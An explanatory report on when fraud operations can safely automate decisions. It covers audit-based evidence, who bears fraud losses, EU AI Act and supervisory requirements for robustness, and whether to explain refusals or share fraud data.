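Before automating a decision, a firm needs recent evidence that the model makes it safely. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes using random audits to get this evidence. The firm sets a limit on the share of fraud among automatically approved payments, then automates only the range of scores for which a cautious estimate of that share stays below the limit.

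In one case from the IEEE-CIS payment data, the limit on the fraud rate for automatic approval was 2%. Simulated audits of 6,643 low-scoring payments found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. A cautious estimate put the fraud rate at 1.9%, so the firm could approve such payments automatically. The next day's 3,267 payments still needed 798 human reviews, including 308 audits of payments the model had approved.

Auditing more payments can reduce the total review work. In Deng's tests on these data, people had to review 27.0% of payments in total when 5% were audited, but 23.2% when 10% were audited, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, the audits themselves raised the total to 37.6%. The choice of limit matters even more, since with a limit of 0.1% instead of 2%, the firm could not automate any of these payments.

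Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about today's payments unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast the risk can change. The firm could automate 84.4% of the payments if the share of fraud couldn't change, but only 5.4% if it could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. Attackers who find a new method could easily cause a faster rise, so a firm that relies on audits also needs caps on what it pays automatically.

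A firm could combine these ideas in five steps:

1. Choose the best realistic alternative, and measure its costs and the fraud it catches on the same cases as the model.
2. Set limits on fraud among approved cases, false alarms, staff workload and the loss from any single method. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) stresses that a firm must not relax its threshold after seeing the test errors.
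3. Have testers who know the design attack the model, and give staff the same false cases, because the calculation depends on the difference between them.
4. Calculate the break-even number of attempts with pessimistic inputs, and compare it with an estimate from random reviews.
5. Estimate how much one working method could take before the firm stopped it.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model beats every alternative even with pessimistic inputs, and the firm could bear the loss from one method | Automate, with random review and caps on total payments |
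| This holds only for small cases | Automate below a sum |
| The model pays only if attacks are rare, and the firm can't yet show that they are | Add review until random checks give an answer |
| No threshold meets all the limits | Do not deploy it to make decisions |

A model that fails could still help staff by summarising files or suggesting which claims to check. A firm that sends only difficult cases to people should also check the rule that selects them. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that such rules can be brittle and recommends monitoring for borderline claims that the system should not have decided alone.

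If the insurer in the worked example reviewed 5% of its automated claims for a year and found no attacks in the 3,500 reviews, it could be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 133 attempts. This figure allows for the half that reviewers miss and the tenth that the model stops. A €1,000 limit becomes the better choice only at 1,100 attempts, and the detector starts to save more than it costs only at 342, so the insurer could automate all 70,000 claims without the detector.

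If the reviews found 20 attacks, the best estimate would be about 890 attempts, with a plausible range from 540 to 1,370. Full automation might still be slightly cheaper, but the range extends past 1,100, and a successful attack method could spread quickly. The insurer would be safer automating only claims below €1,000.

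## Who bears the losses, and what do regulators require?

Part of the loss from an attack often falls on someone other than the insurer, which gives the insurer less reason to prevent it. The cost calculation above assumed that the insurer bears the full amount an attacker takes.

Suppose a detector costs a bank €300,000 a year and prevents €500,000 of fraud. If the bank bears all the losses, it gains €200,000 by using the detector. If customers bear half, the detector saves the bank only €250,000, so the bank loses €50,000 by using it.

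### Three kinds of loss

The table shows who usually bears the loss as of late 2026. It leaves out exceptions, such as customers who were dishonest or grossly careless.

| Loss | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief pays with a stolen card | Bank or shop, apart from up to £35 | Bank or shop, apart from up to €50 | Bank or shop, apart from up to $50 on a credit card |
| A fraudster tricks a customer into making a transfer | The two banks, up to £85,000 | Usually the customer | Usually the customer |
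| An insurer pays a false claim | Insurer, then its customers | Insurer, then its customers | Insurer, then its customers |

When a thief pays with a stolen card, the customer hasn't authorised the payment, so the bank generally has to refund it. The bank can often recover the money from the shop through the card network, especially if the shop didn't ask the buyer to confirm their identity. A bank whose fraud model wrongly approved the payment may therefore lose nothing. On US debit cards, customers who report the theft late can be liable for $500 or more.

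In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks a customer into making a transfer. The customer uses their own phone, so the device and login look normal to the fraud model. The fraudster can also tell the customer which amount to send and how to answer the bank's questions. Because the customer authorised the payment, the law has traditionally left them with the loss.

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The limit is £85,000 per claim, which the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) reduced from £415,000. If a customer loses £200,000, the banks pay at most £85,000, so they save nothing by preventing the other £115,000 of the loss.

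To meet the required standard of caution, customers must pay attention to warnings, report scams promptly, answer requests for information and agree to a police report where required, according to Frontier Economics (2026), the consultancy that evaluated the policy. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness in the first 18 months and returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

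Some evidence suggests that the rule has reduced fraud. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the evaluation found losses had fallen by £73 million a year and scams by about 35,000 cases, with no significant sign that customers had become careless. The firms with the most fraud in the past improved the most. Liability may have given them a reason to act, but firms with unusually high losses often improve anyway.

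The overall reimbursement rate has risen from 54% but is still only 65%. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that some losses fall outside the rule or exceed its limits. The regulator planned a formal consultation on changes for December 2026.

Some British banks want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. They argue that many scams start on social media or by phone, where a bank can't stop them. Splitting a loss gives more companies a reason to act, but each has less to gain. If two banks split the €500,000 of fraud in the first example equally, each would lose €250,000, so neither would buy the €300,000 detector alone, although together they would gain €200,000 from it.

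The EU is also moving some of these losses to payment firms. Its planned Payment Services Regulation treats a transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised, which makes the payment firm liable, and adds rules on fraudsters who pose as bank employees (Linklaters, *PSD3 breakthrough*). It also widens reimbursement duties for APP scams and requires checks that the payee's name matches the account number (Morrison Foerster, *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*). Finologee, a software vendor, expected the EU to publish the regulation in the second half of 2026. Most of it applies 21 months after it enters into force, which means 2028 at the earliest.

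Nobody outside the insurer asks for the money back after a false insurance claim. Suppose an insurer with 500,000 customers pays €10 million a year in false claims and recovers it by adding €20 to each premium. If its competitors lose about as much, they can all charge the extra €20. An insurer that halved its losses could undercut them by €10, so competition gives insurers a reason to reduce these losses, but only the ones they know about. An insurer that has recorded the false claims as honest may conclude that repairs have become more expensive.

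### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most direct attempt to make firms protect models against manipulation. Its main requirements cover only "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by purpose. Article 15 deals with ordinary errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise distinguishes non-adversarial from adversarial robustness.

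A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to ordinary errors. If it keeps learning after deployment, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This resembles the loop in which a missed fraud becomes training data. But none of the banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning on its own, so this duty may not apply to banks that retrain their models periodically.

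The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Developers must, "where appropriate", include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and evasion.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't explicitly require tests by adaptive attackers. A developer might therefore try to comply by testing only fixed attacks, even though Carlini and Wagner showed that such tests can mislead. But a rule that named particular attacks would soon be out of date, and a small lender may not need the same tests as a large bank. The Act leaves it to the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

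### Which systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for credit and insurance. The table combines them with the Act's own list.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores consumers' creditworthiness for a loan | Yes |
| Detects forged payslips in loan applications | No, if fraud detection is its main purpose |
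| Looks for money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes, even if it has a fraud detection feature |
| Sets prices for motor or home insurance | No |
| Decides whether a private health insurance claim is valid | No |
| Scores card payments for fraud | No, because the list doesn't include it |
| Flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits | Yes |

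Most of the fraud models discussed so far therefore fall outside Article 15. The loan models that researchers attacked would be covered if lenders used them to assess consumers. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list, though the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks.

The exception for fraud detection lets lenders introduce new checks without meeting every high-risk requirement. But a false alarm can harm an honest applicant as much as a low credit score can. The European Commission treats fraud flags in public benefits as high-risk because they can delay or prevent a payment. A delayed private health claim could cause similar hardship, but the draft puts claims management outside the high-risk category.

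These classifications could still change. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Which dates apply now?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the credit and insurance systems above, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so firms shouldn't count on another delay if the standards are late.

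A private firm's system already in use by that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count. A lender may therefore have a reason to keep an old credit model, even if a redesign would make it harder to manipulate.

Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system still counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

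Since 2 August 2026, another part of the AI Act has required providers of image generators and similar tools to mark their output in a form that software can read. Providers with tools already on the market had until 2 December. An insurer could look for these marks in claim photographs, but a forger can remove the mark or use a tool whose developer ignores the rule, so a missing mark, like a missing provenance record, proves little about whether a photograph is genuine.

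### What supervisors expect

Existing insurance law is binding and already covers EU insurers' AI models, separately from the AI Act. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) is not binding, but it explains to national supervisors how to apply that law, with stricter expectations for riskier systems. According to DLA Piper (2025), insurers should make their systems resilient to threats such as data poisoning and have plans to keep operating if a system fails.

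One of those laws, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), comes closest to requiring tests by adaptive attackers. It requires selected financial firms to have testers attack their live systems as real attackers would, generally every three years. These tests cover the technology behind a firm's critical functions. A tester could include the fraud model, but DORA doesn't specifically require anyone to test that model with altered claims or payments.

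US insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC adopted AI principles in 2020 and a model bulletin in 2023, and in 2025 it asked for views on a possible model law (Mondaq, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*). It can't impose these texts, so their effect depends on each state.

In March 2026, 12 states began testing a set of questions for examining insurers' use of AI. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists four parts, covering how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs it, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that the surveys of insurers were to run until 30 September. An insurer's answers could show that it has never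 tested its claims model against manipulation, but a good written answer wouldn't show that the model is safe.

US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the agency that supervises national banks, discusses how to develop, validate and monitor models, including those bought from vendors. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover the language models open to prompt injection. The agencies plan to ask for views on banks' use of AI.

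| Text | Binding? | Does it require tests by adaptive attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk credit and insurance systems from 2 December 2027 | Not explicitly |
| DORA | Yes | For selected firms' critical systems, but not specifically for fraud models |
| EIOPA's opinion | No, but it interprets binding law | No |
| NAIC's model bulletin | Depends on the state | No |
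| US model-risk guidance | No | No |

### Should a firm explain a refusal?

When an insurer refuses a claim by mistake, an honest customer needs to know the reason in order to correct it. If the insurer tells a driver that weather records show no hail that day, the driver can reply that the nearest weather station was 20 kilometres away. But a dishonest driver given the same reason learns to choose a day with recorded hail next time.

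Some laws already require firms to explain their decisions. US lenders must give applicants the main specific reasons for refusing credit, and EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. Anti-money-laundering rules, by contrast, generally forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

A refusal already gives an attacker information, which weakens the case for secrecy. In Carminati and colleagues' experiments, knowing which features the bank used made little difference to an attacker's success, but those attackers did not receive an explanation of each refusal. A message that a €900 payment would have passed at €780 would save a thief several attempts.

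The best reasons for an insurer to give when it refuses a claim are those that honest customers can check and attackers can't easily get around. A mismatch with hospital records qualifies, unless the hospital is involved in the fraud. A forensic score of 0.71 against a limit of 0.70 does not, because the customer can't correct it and a forger can keep editing until the score falls. If a score like this is the only reason to refuse a claim, the insurer should investigate further before deciding.

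### Should firms share fraud data?

In the earlier example, where an attacker reused one method at five insurers, a prompt warning from the first insurer would have turned the attacker's profit into a loss. Sharing warnings also helps small insurers, which may see too few attacks to recognise a pattern.

But sharing fraud flags can also spread mistakes. Suppose one insurer wrongly flags 1% of its 100,000 honest customers and adds those 1,000 people to a shared database. If four other insurers refuse anyone in the database, those customers can't get cover by switching to any of them. Each refusal may also look like independent evidence of fraud, although they all rely on the first insurer's flag.

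If large insurers keep a database to themselves, new companies will also be at a disadvantage. Opening it to everyone solves that problem, but detailed data on claims and prices could help competitors coordinate what they charge. If all the members use the same model or threshold, an attacker who gets past one may get past them all.

Firms can reduce these risks by sharing signs of an attack, such as the perceptual hash of a reused photograph or the account that received stolen money, instead of lists of suspected customers. An account number can still identify a person, and that person may be a victim of identity theft. Firms should therefore delete old entries, give people a way to correct false ones, and treat a match as a reason to investigate.
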